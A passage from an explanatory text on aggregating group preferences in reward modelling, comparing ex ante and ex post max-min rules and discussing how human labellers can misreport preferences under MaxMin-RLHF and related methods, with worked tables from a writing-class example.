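Policy B works like insurance for person 1. It raises their worst outcome from −1 to 1 but lowers both people's expected values, from 2.5 each under A to 2.4 for person 1 and 2 for person 2. The ex ante rule compares the lower expected value under each policy, so it selects A, by 2.5 to 2. The ex post rule takes the value for whoever is worse off in each case and averages it across cases, weighted by probability. Under A that value is −1 or 2.5, which averages 1.45. Under B it is 1 or 2, which averages 1.7, so the rule selects B.

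Mongin and Pivato also consider taking a single minimum over every combination of person and state, which is the same as the merged minimum. It selects B because B's lowest figure is 1 and A's is −1. They call this rule "too crude a procedure" when society can estimate the probabilities. If the chance of bad luck were one in a thousand, the ex ante and ex post rules would both select A, but the merged minimum would still select B. Similarly, the merged minimum ignores how likely it is that group 2's value is really as low as 0.4.

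A developer has to choose between ex ante and ex post only if they average over the uncertainty. If they use a confidence set for each group instead, they take one minimum over the groups and another over each group's confidence set, and the order of the two minimums doesn't change the result.

Neither rule seems fully satisfactory to Mongin and Pivato, who compare three more policies to show why. Their numbers could also describe the writing class, with three comments as the policies and two equally likely hypotheses about what the students want.

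| Comment | Scores for the two halves if hypothesis 1 is true | Scores if hypothesis 2 is true | Ex ante | Ex post | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Z | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X treats the two halves identically whatever happens. Y gives them equal expected scores but always leaves one half with nothing, and Z always favours the first half. The ex ante rule ranks X and Y equally, and the ex post rule ranks Y and Z equally. Mongin and Pivato think an egalitarian should rank X above Y above Z, so they recommend a weighted mixture of the two rules.

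One reason to rank Y above Z is that Y gives both halves the same chance of benefiting. That is a good reason when the outcome is still undetermined, as it is before a fair lottery is drawn. With reward models, the students already have their preferences, and only the developer's knowledge of them is incomplete. If hypothesis 1 is true, the second half never had any chance of benefiting from Y. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) treats objective and subjective uncertainty separately, and the uncertainty here is subjective. This seems to weaken the case for the ex ante rule, though Y still has the advantage that the developer isn't knowingly favouring one half.

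A developer using the ex post rule also needs to know how the groups' errors are related. Under both X and Y, each half of the class has an expected score of 0.5 and a possible range from 0 to 1. Separate confidence sets would therefore be the same for both comments, even though only Y is certain to fail somebody. Reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to be wrong together, which makes the X pattern more likely, but the developer would have to measure this.

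### Incentives to misreport

If a group's interval depends on how many comparisons it supplies, the merged minimum gives the group a reason to supply fewer. If group 1 had supplied a thirty-sixth as many comparisons and its estimate had stayed the same, its interval would be about six times as wide, or ±0.3. Its lower bound would then be 0.3, which would give it priority over group 2.

People can also answer falsely. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if nobody can expect to get a better policy for themselves by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof.

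The example for the second method has two labellers and a policy that maximises average welfare. The first labeller cares only about one feature and the second only about another. Response a has ½ of each feature, and response b has ¾ of the first and none of the second. If both label truthfully, a has a total value of 1 and b has ¾, so training selects a and the first labeller gets ½. If she instead labels as though she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first, a appears worthless to her, its total falls to ½, and training selects b. She then gets ¾ and the other labeller gets nothing.

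A group can also manipulate a max-min objective by exaggerating its preferences. In the writing class, suppose the developer centres each half's scores on zero and must choose a single comment. The first half could choose the blunt comment over each of the others 88% of the time, which would put the blunt comment's score 2 above theirs. Truthful answers would have put it only 0.4 and 1 above them.

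| Comment | Second half, truthful | First half, truthful | Lowest score | First half, exaggerating | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | −0.53 | 0.47 | −0.53 | 1.33 | −0.53 |
| B (mixed) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| C (encouraging) | 0.47 | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Max-min selects B when the labels are truthful, which is worth 0.6 to each half on the original scale, but the exaggerated labels make it select A, which is worth 1 to the first half and 0 to the second. By making B look terrible for themselves, the students in the first half exploit the protection for the worst-off group. This works only if the developer has to choose one comment. If the assistant could randomise, the same labels would lead it to give A only 38% of the time and C otherwise, and the first half would get 0.38, less than it would have got by being truthful.

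Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest labeller overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. This reduces average welfare under the pessimistic method almost to zero, although nearly the maximum was possible. This is a worst case and doesn't show how much labellers lie in practice.

Making a method strategyproof can reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat training as an election in which the responses are the candidates, and apply a classic voting theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same labeller or always choose between the same two responses. With k labellers, such a method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. They don't prove a similar result for the worst-off group's welfare.

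One proposed compromise is nearly strategyproof. It estimates each labeller's reward weights, builds a confidence set around each estimate, and takes the median weight on each feature across the labellers. It then selects the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the confidence sets allow. Exaggerating has little effect on a median, which doesn't depend on how far an extreme answer lies from the middle. The remaining gain from lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller, provided each labeller's comparisons cover every policy that training might produce.

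The guarantee also requires that policies can vary the average level of each feature independently of the others. This would fail if, for example, more detailed answers were always longer. The proof that the policy approaches the best average welfare also assumes that the median weight is close to the mean weight when there are many labellers, which may not hold in a divided population. If 60% of a class mildly prefers encouragement and 40% strongly prefers bluntness, the mean can favour bluntness while the median favours encouragement.

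Using the median also removes the protection that the minimum was meant to provide. If 80% of the students put the same positive weight on encouragement, that weight is the median whatever the other 20% report. The minority then can't gain by lying, but its truthful answers don't affect that weight either.
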